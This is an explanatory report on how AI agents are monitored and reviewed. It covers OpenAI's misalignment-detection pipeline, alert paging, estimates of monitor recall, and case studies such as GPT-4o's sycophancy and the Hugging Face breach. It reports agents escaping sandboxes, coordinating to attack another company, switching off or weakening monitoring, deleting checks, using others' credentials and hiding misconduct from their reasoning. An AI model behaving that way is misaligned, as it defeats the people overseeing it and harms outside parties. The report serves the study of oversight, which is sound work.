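- When an AI reviewer cleared eight harmless actions and passed on the rest, people approved 46% of the seven.
- People who had set their own rules beforehand received about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw.

The rule-setters could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision and then approved the actions when asked. Overall, this design blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than asking about everything. The comparison of approval rates is less reliable, because the rule-setters saw only the actions they had marked "ask". Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so the experiment shows little about fatigue that builds up over weeks.

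### Reviewers who disagree

Reviewers who pay full attention may still reach different verdicts. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, German participants said they preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, so all-German and all-Italian panels would tend to choose differently from the same pairs. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the agent read the bank transactions, and the other 22 refused.

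People can disagree even about questions that look factual. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had an agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The three participants who noticed that ticket prices varied by day each wanted the calculation to use a different price, either the average, the highest or the weekend price.

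Such disagreement makes automation bias hard to measure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling a reviewer's decision biased assumes someone knows what the unbiased decision would be. In hiring, the company that built a system and the company that uses it may define fairness differently, and it is unclear whose definition the reviewer should follow.

The choice of reviewers can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose 30% of caseworkers and 70% of former applicants would object to the benefits assistant's warnings about penalties. If panel members judge independently and the majority decides, a panel of three caseworkers has a 22% chance of objecting. Replacing one caseworker with a former applicant raises the chance to 38%, and a panel of three former applicants has a 78% chance. These figures are invented, and none of the experiments above gave the same ethical flag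 to panels with different backgrounds.

### Judging first, planted cases and second reviewers

Asking reviewers to reach their own verdict before they see the machine's might reduce automation bias. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that future work try measures of this type with agents. The Joint Research Centre's participants stated their preferences before seeing any advice, and the advice still changed their choices. This is a weak test, because they stated general preferences and did not judge each pair in advance.

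Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's is also harder with flags than with job applicants, because a caseworker who receives a flag already knows that the monitor objected. The agency could hide this by mixing unflagged conversations into the queue, but caseworkers would then have more to read, and a smaller share of it would contain real problems.

The evidence is better for planted cases, which are known problems that an organisation adds to a reviewer's work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, improved detection in the ordinary ones. The partial eta squared was 0.25, where 0.14 conventionally counts as a large effect,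 and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit was larger for the letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at items that shared features with that letter, but did not examine more items overall.

This limitation is serious for unanticipated issues. If an agency plants examples of deception, its caseworkers may become better at finding deception but no better at noticing discouragement. The agency cannot plant examples of a problem that nobody has thought of, although planting varied examples might help caseworkers notice problems similar to one of them.

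Results outside Becker's laboratory are also mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted scans did no better than having two people read each scan. Of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards can help too, but that rarity affected performance more than reward did.

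Planted cases are still useful for measuring what reviewers miss. Airport scanners already insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage, and in the United States screeners who find too few must retrain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar tests for people who approve agents' actions, along with tracking how long they spend on each request and how often they overrule the agent. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that neither monitors nor people catch. This matters because, by their estimate, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches a dedicated human safety review.

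A second reviewer is a more familiar safeguard, but the evidence for it is inconsistent. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which using two searchers reduced the rarity effect and another in which it did not.

Yan's figures suggest that a second reviewer might help mainly by stopping excessive actions that people disagree about, such as reading bank transactions. If two people had to approve each action, and they decided independently at the same rates as the people who judged every action, they would approve about 20% of the excessive actions instead of 40%, and about 89% of the necessary ones instead of 94%. An unrequested call to the airport, which 88% of individuals approved, would still go ahead 78% of the time. The benefits assistant's replies are probably like the airport call, because each one looks helpful to nearly everybody.

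### Summaries of long records

Reviewers who see only the final action may lack the evidence they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the violation.

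They divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
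| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary may have helped further. After adjustment, its advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary did not help when a violation depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

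The volunteers also had accurate summaries. In a separate test, the software that would produce such summaries detected 89.2% of violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would get no warning about roughly one in nine.

A clearer display can make people more confident in their mistakes. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The new display listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants (Hedges' g, a standardised difference, was 0.18). Participants took about 230 seconds to spot a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, the new display raised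 their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 (g = 0.85).

One possible reason is that the display repeated the agent's errors. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. In an earlier study by the same group, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. They identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process and 65% when shown a list of requirements, although the two displays covered different tasks.

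An AI summary of a flagged benefits conversation could also be accurate and still omit the three warnings about penalties. A link to the conversation would help only if the caseworker had a reason to open it.

### Specialists and people affected

Expertise in the task seems to help. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Expertise in ethics may matter less, since professional philosophers in the experiments by Kilov and colleagues did no better than other people at listing morally relevant features. For the benefits assistant, the most useful specialist may be someone who has spent years helping people with claims.

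The argument for including carers is that they know how a warning about penalties sounds to someone exhausted and unsure of her rights, but none of these experiments tested a panel of affected people. The preference for applicants of one's own nationality suggests that carers might notice harm to carers and overlook harm to pensioners. An agency could try such a panel by having carers and caseworkers separately review the same unflagged conversations, then comparing their objections.

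### Carrying the results over to agents

Baggage and cancer screeners look for predefined targets in one image at a time, and opening the bag or taking a biopsy can usually confirm whether the target is there. Content moderators read posts that are mostly short and self-contained. An AI agent's record may run to millions of tokens, and the ethical problem may lie in how two distant steps relate. Rarity and habit probably affect people who read such records too, since both effects depend on expectation and attention rather than on the type of material. But the effects could differ greatly in size, and remedies that rely on known targets will transfer least well.

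Experiments with agents are closer to the real task, but they still use short records. Hossain and colleagues' longest record had 12 steps, and Dissanayake and colleagues used single Python functions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 developers, notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. People at work have other things to do, so they may check less than volunteers who know they are there to check.

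Technical difficulty adds to this, because a reviewer who cannot follow the steps may judge only the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and calls for supervision while the agent is working. That would make it easier to intervene but would require constant attention.

Most of these experiments concern faulty work or unauthorised actions, as do most developers' monitors. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to the benefits assistant because it concerns manipulative website designs. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. However, the manipulation in that study came from the websites,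 and the agent worked for the person supervising it, whereas the benefits assistant would itself be the source of the pressure.

The lack of a settled right answer is the hardest difference to overcome. Hossain and colleagues could mark an approval as wrong because the user had given an explicit instruction, and Yan could do so because the task was fixed. Gaudeul and colleagues didn't need a right answer for any single case because they measured whether choices favoured one group across thousands of decisions. A benefits agency could similarly check whether its caseworkers dismiss flags about carers more often than comparable flags about other applicants, but only if it had thought to record who was a carer.

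## What running systems report about their own monitoring

Experiments test monitors and reviewers on cases that researchers have prepared. Evidence about monitoring in everyday use comes mostly from the companies that do it, and most of it concerns AI agents working inside those companies. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described its system for detecting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the company wants.

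### OpenAI's system, stage by stage

NDTV Profit and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article in Spanish, describe the system's stages.

| Stage | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | The model's internal activity | Flagged activity, plus a random 5% of the rest, goes to the reviewer |
| AI reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools | Suspicious cases go to investigating agents |
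| Investigating agents | The agent's whole history | One looks for security incidents, another for behaviour worth studying |
| Cross-check | Network logs, other system records and past incidents | The security investigator decides whether to alert a person |
| Human responders | The evidence and the affected systems | They contain the incident |

Suppose an agent assigned to fix a program opens a file of passwords. The probes detect a suspicious pattern. The reviewer reads the recent conversation, with the same context the agent had when it acted, and finds nothing that allows the agent to open the file. An investigating agent then reads the full record and may discover that the user gave permission three hours earlier, which would resolve the concern. If nobody gave permission and the agent claims it copied nothing, the cross-check can compare that claim with the network logs.

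The most advanced training runs and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes. The cross-check applies only to sensitive work, which includes Codex, evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). For other work, the security investigator can alert a person without a cross-check.

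The random 5% sample is the part of the design most directly aimed at unexpected problems. According to Diario TI, OpenAI sends it for review because the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. However, the sample goes to the same AI reviewer as everything else. This reviewer would probably miss an unfamiliar way of humiliating someone, though it might well notice an unfamiliar kind of deception.

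The alignment investigator examines a wider range of behaviour than the security investigator, including behaviour that may deserve research but poses no immediate security risk. Alignment reviewers also compare reports across cases, because an agent that leaves a failed test out of its summary once may have been careless, but forty such reports would suggest a pattern.

For training runs and Codex, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more text. A long-running agent might go hours without reaching either point, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, NDTV Profit reports.

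OpenAI does not use its monitors to penalise a model during training. A model penalised for revealing misconduct in its reasoning could learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning while still engaging in it, and OpenAI says it has observed this. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a monitor, and keeps the sample in the training data. This preserves the model's reasoning as evidence for the monitor, but presumably lets training reinforce some misconduct that received a high reward.

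Even so, the evidence may get worse. OpenAI says that advanced models, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. *Astra is hard to monitor* includes a warning, apparently from OpenAI, that if future generations become harder to monitor in the same way, the company would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

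### Who gets an alert, and when

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI pages its security team immediately only for alerts at P0, its highest severity level. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only where OpenAI has paging switched on. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent the company from paging people around the clock for all kinds of work.

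| Work | What OpenAI monitors | When alerts can page someone |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Every reinforcement learning run of the most capable models | At any hour |
| Internal use of Codex | All of it | Paging is off |
| Evaluations and other internal work | All evaluations and tool use with the most capable models, and most work with somewhat weaker ones | During working hours |
| Customers' use of tools | Some use of models above a critical level of cybersecurity capability | OpenAI staff do not routinely review flagged cases |

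Here, "most capable" means at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and the somewhat weaker models are those OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

The restriction to working hours makes a large difference because agents also work at night. A schedule of nine to five, Monday to Friday, would cover only 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An alert that arrived at a random time would wait about 15 hours on average before paging anyone, and one that arrived at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours.

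The flag that a person began reviewing within three minutes came from frontier training, the only kind of work where an alert can wake a responder at night. That response time is a poor guide to how soon someone would see an alert about a coding agent on a Saturday.

Some critical alerts can already pause the affected work automatically. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit the harm done overnight, although a false alarm could stop useful work until morning. If checks run every 30 minutes and a responder is paged within 15 minutes, the responder would typically learn of a serious action within 45 minutes, provided the monitor catches it at the next check.

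### What the monitors find

OpenAI discloses examples of misbehaviour under a voluntary scheme. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In two cases disclosed in October, agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the monitoring, and neither case received a P0 rating. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has also seen several agents launch new deployments with monitoring turned off. OpenAI was still monitoring those agents, but not the deployments they launched.

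Such cases make it risky to assume that a company's monitoring coverage will stay as stated. A company may monitor every agent its staff start but miss the agents that those agents start. OpenAI plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that does not meet this requirement.

OpenAI also runs audits in which AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour in models. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a summary in Japanese, these audits found models that used another person's credentials, deleted checks that were slowing their work, or invented substitute data without telling the user. The audits cannot show how often models do these things in real use.

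Nearly everything on these lists is deception or unauthorised action. That may partly reflect how agents misbehave, but it also reflects what OpenAI looks for, so the lack of humiliating or unfair replies in the disclosures is not evidence that such replies are rarer.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on the model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on its siblings Terra and Luna, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's description gives no numerical detection rates, so readers cannot tell whether the best monitor caught 60% of the test cases or 95%. Even a published rate would apply only to the kinds of problem that OpenAI knew well enough to record or simulate.

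### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 internal transcripts that its monitors flag each week. Whether this is enough depends on what the automated filter discards. If 1% of the discarded transcripts showed real problems, the filter would discard about 1,000 real cases a week. If staff also read 50 discarded transcripts at random each week, they would find none of these cases in about 60% of weeks, but would find six or seven on average over 13 weeks. A catch rate for the first monitor alone would not account for the problems that the filter discards.

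Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes followed by an AI reviewer to detect misuse by customers. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research round-up, compares the two systems:

- Anthropic's probes read all the layers of the model and judge a request together with its answer. They look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and judge only the request. They look for help with cyberattacks.

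Anthropic's system did well when testers tried to get around it. Google DeepMind's system dealt with a harder subject, and known tricks for evading safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method tested.

Neither system checks for misconduct by the model itself. Google DeepMind's system never examines the model's answers, so it could not detect the benefits assistant's discouraging replies even with different categories. When a carer asks about her entitlement, only the assistant's reply is harmful.

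### Estimating what a monitor misses

A developer can estimate its monitor's recall in real use by auditing a random sample of unflagged activity. Suppose the benefits agency's monitor raises flags for a month, and caseworkers confirm 140 as real problems. The agency then takes a random 5% of the unflagged conversations, has people read them carefully, and finds three more. Each conversation in the sample stands for 20, so the monitor has missed about 60 problems. Estimated recall is

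140 / (140 + 60) = 70%.

With only three finds, this estimate is very uncertain. Under the usual assumption that rare finds follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% range for the average number of problems found by audits like this one is 0.62 to 8.8. At the low end, an audit would find three or more problems only 2.5% of the time, and at the high end it would find three or fewer equally rarely. Dividing both ends by 0.05 gives between 12 and 175 missed problems, so recall is between about 44% and 92%.

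An audit could find no missed problems even if there were many. If the monitor had missed 60, a 5% sample would contain none of them about one time in twenty. An agency whose audit found nothing could therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the monitor had caught at least about 70% of the problems.

A larger sample narrows the range but takes longer to read. If the agency read 20% of the unflagged conversations and found 12 problems, the estimate would still be 70%, but the range would be about 57% to 82%. With 100,000 unflagged conversations, a 5% sample contains 5,000. One person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 800 hours to read them, and a 20% sample would take four times as long.

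The agency could instead read more of the conversations most likely to contain problems. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations ended in an abandoned claim, and these include 45 of the 60 missed problems. If the agency still read 5,000 conversations, but took half from this group and half from the rest, it would expect to find about 23 problems instead of three. That would give it many more cases to learn from, but its estimate of the total number of missed problems would improve less. The standard error, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be, would fall from about 34 missed problems to about 24, because the agency would still read very few of the other conversations.

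Using an AI model to read the sample saves time, but the audit then counts only the problems the model detects. If the three problems it found in the 5% sample were only half of those present, the monitor would have missed about 120 problems, and its recall would be 54%.

This limits what OpenAI can learn from its own 5% sample. OpenAI can estimate the probes' recall by comparing what the AI reviewer finds in the sample with what it finds in flagged activity, but only for problems the reviewer can detect. Somebody has to examine activity the reviewer has cleared to find out what it misses. OpenAI does list audits of current internal traffic among its methods, separately from its tests on recorded incidents.

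The number of problems a company reports is a poor measure of how its systems behave without an estimate of the monitor's recall. Suppose one company confirms 200 problems with a monitor that has 80% recall, and another confirms 50 with a monitor that has 20% recall. Both had 250 problems, but the company with the better monitor appears to have four times as many as the other. A company can also halve its count by raising the threshold for a flag, without changing its model. Counts from different periods are comparable only if the threshold and review method stay the same, or if an audit corrects for the change.

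### What outsiders have checked

A company that chooses its own samples, thresholds and disclosures could make its monitoring look better than it is, even without intending to. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, covering a developer's systems, staff and documents. They would check whether a monitoring system covers the agent activity that matters, whether it reliably flags harmful behaviour, and whether people escalate and review the flags properly. This access would also let evaluators draw their own random sample instead of accepting the developer's.

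Two tests suggest that outsiders find problems insiders have missed. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitors and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, later tested the version of OpenAI's system in use before its expansion. Diario TI reports that up to about a tenth of the Codex traffic meant for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

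Gaps in coverage reduce overall recall because a monitor can't catch problems in activity it doesn't cover. If a monitor covers 90% of activity and catches 70% of the problems there, it catches 63% of all problems when they are spread evenly. If the unmonitored 10% contains 30% of the problems, perhaps because some agents switch monitoring off, the monitor catches 49%.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims that evaluators would test inside a company. One is that the developer can trust the monitor, and others concern coverage and the ability to detect an agent running outside the company's control. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it examines. This matters for ethical issues even if the monitor has no tendency to cover for the agent. If a developer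 has trained both models to treat accurate, polite answers as good ones, both will tend to approve of the benefits assistant.

The outside evidence is still limited. Charnock and colleagues point out that the early assessments involved few evaluators, short visits and a narrow range of activity. They want continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether a removal affected their conclusions. Unresolved serious concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that did not resolve them, to the government.

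The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with its safety requirements. But the law focuses on catastrophic risk, and the proposed assessments would start with agent monitoring, security controls and model alignment inside the company. At first, independent evaluators will therefore mostly check how well companies look for problems they already monitor, though Charnock and colleagues hope that broader assessments will later uncover more "unknown unknowns".

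### Wider harms in consumer products

Unfairness, manipulation and loss of dignity are harder to monitor than unauthorised action, partly because the evidence is more scattered. When an agent opens a forbidden file, one record can contain both the prohibition and the action. Unfairness can often be detected only by comparing how the system treated many different people. Whether a reply manipulated someone depends on what that person would have done without it, and whether it was degrading depends partly on how they experienced it.

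OpenAI's external monitoring does little to fill this gap. It covers tool use by models above the critical cybersecurity threshold, and only in some of the company's APIs. When it finds a problem, it can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This suits a programmer supervising a coding agent. But in the benefits case, the user is the applicant and the agency's security team deals with intruders, so neither is well placed to notice that the assistant discourages carers.

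Sheahan's search of ChatGPT conversations comes much closer to monitoring for wider harms because it starts from users' reactions instead of a list of forbidden actions. It could find an applicant who became upset, but it would miss harm that doesn't show in the user's reaction, as when a carer thanks the assistant and never applies.

HeadTopics reports that OpenAI also uses anonymised real conversations to compare how different models behave before a wider release. The benefits agency could put last month's questions from carers to the current version of its assistant and to a new one. It might find that the new version mentions penalties before the entitlement in 70% of replies, compared with 20% for the current version. This would not show whether more carers would give up, because the recorded carers were responding to the current version.

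To measure whether its replies discourage people from applying, the agency would need to vary the replies and see what people do. It could show half of them the entitlement first and the other half the penalties first, then compare how many apply. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second applied, with 1,000 people in each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The agency would then have evidence of discouragement without deciding whether any single reply was wrong. However, it would knowingly be giving half of the people the more discouraging version, so it would need to watch the results and stop as soon as the difference became clear.

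### The privacy objection

Monitoring for wider harms means examining what people tell AI systems in confidence. Someone who asks the benefits assistant about a carer's payment may describe her husband's illness, her debts and how badly she is coping. She agreed to share this to get advice, and may not expect strangers to read it. The agency could also use the records for other purposes, such as investigating fraud. If applicants suspected this, some would stop asking honest questions, and the monitoring itself would discourage people from claiming.

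One reply is that software does nearly all the reading. OpenAI's external system does not routinely pass flagged cases to its human reviewers, so fewer people see private material. This protects against embarrassment and gossip, but not against an organisation that acts on what its software finds. It also removes the people most likely to notice a kind of wrong that the software was not built to detect.

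A stricter safeguard is to keep no records. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's external monitoring honors the company's agreements with some customers to retain none of their data, and that this can limit the context available to the monitor. This limitation is serious when the harm comes from a sequence of replies, as with the benefits assistant.

Anthropic's Clio removes names and groups similar conversations, which allows some later analysis without exposing most individuals. However, the minimum group size that protects people also hides rare problems.

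Asking permission respects people's choices better, but it can bias an audit. Suppose 60% of satisfied applicants let the agency read their conversations, but only 30% of discouraged ones do. The audit would find about half as many problems as it should. In the example with 140 confirmed cases and 60 missed ones, the agency would estimate that it had missed only 30, and would calculate a recall of 82% instead of 70%.

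The objection is weaker for monitoring a company's own coding agents, since staff generally expect an employer to keep records of work on its systems. That may be one reason companies monitor their internal agents much more closely than their consumer products. For a benefits assistant, a small random audit is easier to justify than having people read everything, because it leaves 95% of unflagged conversations unread. The agency would need to tell applicants about the audit, remove names before anyone reads the sample, and forbid the auditors from passing anything to the fraud team.

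## Cases in which flags came early, late or not at all

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public dates to trace each problem from the first action to the remedy, whereas figures for coverage and recall describe a monitoring system as a whole. All five are from OpenAI, partly because the company has published so much about them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have also admitted that their agents tried to reach websites outside their remit.

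| Case | Action began | First flag | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | Before release, from testers | Released the update, then withdrew it from 28 April |
| Hugging Face breach | May 2026 | Late May, from an internal team | Repaired a service in early July, and began stopping the evaluations on 19 July |
| Training run that reached the internet | September 2026 | Within 15 minutes, from a monitor | Began a review three minutes later, and stopped the run 2.5 hours after that |
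| Access to Australia's Medicare website | June 2026 | August 2026 | Told the Australian government in September |
| Tumbler Ridge attacker's account | By June 2025 | June 2025, from an automated system | Banned the account, and contacted police after the attack in February 2026 |

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Of the five cases, this is the closest to the benefits assistant, because the fault lay in how the model treated its users, not in breaking into anything or deceiving its developers.

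The first flag came before release, from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. They felt that this one was slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to release it because of those users' reactions.

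The user trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy because people often like being agreed with. One change in the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' approval probably helped cause the problem and then helped the model pass its review. A benefits agency would make a similar mistake if it judged its assistant by the satisfaction of applicants who completed a claim.

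Sycophancy was, strictly speaking, a known kind of problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but no test before release measured it.

The case for listening to OpenAI's testers is clearer in hindsight than it was before the release. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that a release involves perhaps hundreds of signals, and says that relying on impressions feels risky. If a company ran 200 checks and each gave a false warning 2% of the time, a release would produce four false warnings on average. A company that stopped for every vague worry would rarely release anything. But none of the good scores measured what was bothering OpenAI's testers, so the scores were not evidence that the testers were wrong. OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and asked them to work out what felt wrong.

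OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough in users' feedback and its own data to act. Late that night, it quickly removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, and users had the faulty version for three days before the first remedy.

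In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Their doubts appeared only in a longer account three days later. The company had overruled people who noticed a problem before release, but readers of the first account alone would reasonably have concluded that nobody had noticed anything.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even if the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good.

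### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the monitors that read its agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

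That gap in coverage is only part of the explanation, because people and other tools had noticed some of the agents' activity well before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in a shared service. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
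- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation and found that agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, another alert followed after the agents' activity had put the service out of action. Responders found that agents had administrator access, so they took the service offline and closed the known weaknesses. The repair also happened to erase the message board.
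- On 7 July, the evaluations resumed. The next day, agents regained internet access and built a new message board.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led the company to begin stopping the evaluations.

The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board, although others in the company had seen it in May and June. Each group saw something fairly limited, such as one agent's odd behaviour, a noisy test or a broken service, but together these observations pointed to agents that kept escaping and had begun to cooperate. The July responders also treated the problem mainly as a software weakness, so they repaired the software and let the same kind of agent start again.

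The decision of 27 June may have looked reasonable at the time, because the evaluation asked agents to attack software and a security alert was therefore less surprising than one from an office assistant would have been. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response.

The people affected learned of the breach from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, informed Hugging Face and told the public the following day. Traces of the intrusion remained in OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July another internal model, in a separate test, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator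 access.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Later analysis found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A monitor with limited capacity could therefore have started with the agents stuck on those tasks.

OpenAI also gave access to three outside investigators, who worked at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which Redwood Research also published, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has published reasoning in which individual agents recognised that they were attacking another company, probably without authorisation, and carried on. Other agents called the activity unethical and refused to take part. A monitor that read this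 reasoning would have had plain evidence from single agents, even if it missed the scale of the cooperation. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, therefore seems to have overstated the case when he told The Indian Express that none of these agents looked suspicious individually and that the danger emerged only at the level of the group.

### Replaying the incident

OpenAI has since tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the agents' recorded activity. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to intervene before the agents reached external services. Diario TI points out that the replay is the company's own reconstruction and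 that nobody has published an independent check of it.

After the incident, OpenAI also used what it had learned to improve its monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour involved, an advantage the system would not have with a new problem. Catching those behaviours in a replay is useful because similar ones may return, but it is weak evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar one.

The 30-minute figure also depends on the starting point. The gap of more than 30 hours suggests that OpenAI counted from the night of 9 July, when an agent got past the network controls. Agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks earlier. The published result does not show whether the system would have raised an alert then, when stopping the agents would have prevented much more.

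Even a prompt alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, responders had an alert and two weeks to prevent the breach, but the run continued. OpenAI's later change to its rules may therefore matter as much as the new monitors. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June the run continued unless staff found a reason to stop it.

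### An alert within 15 minutes

The response was much faster in September 2026, when a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. In that run, mentioned earlier, a person was reviewing the flag within 18 minutes. Business Today notes that the team could investigate while the run was still under way.

This time, the monitors covered the work and an alert could page someone at any hour. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around Sunday, 20 September. Being able to page someone on a weekend may therefore have mattered.

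Most of the delay came in the 2.5 hours between the start of that review and the end of the run. If the alert was among the most severe and the responder could not rule it out, the 30-minute rule would have paused the run about two hours sooner. The responder may have had good reasons to keep watching the agent, since a stopped run reveals less about what the agent is trying to do, but the agent still had a route to the internet during that time.

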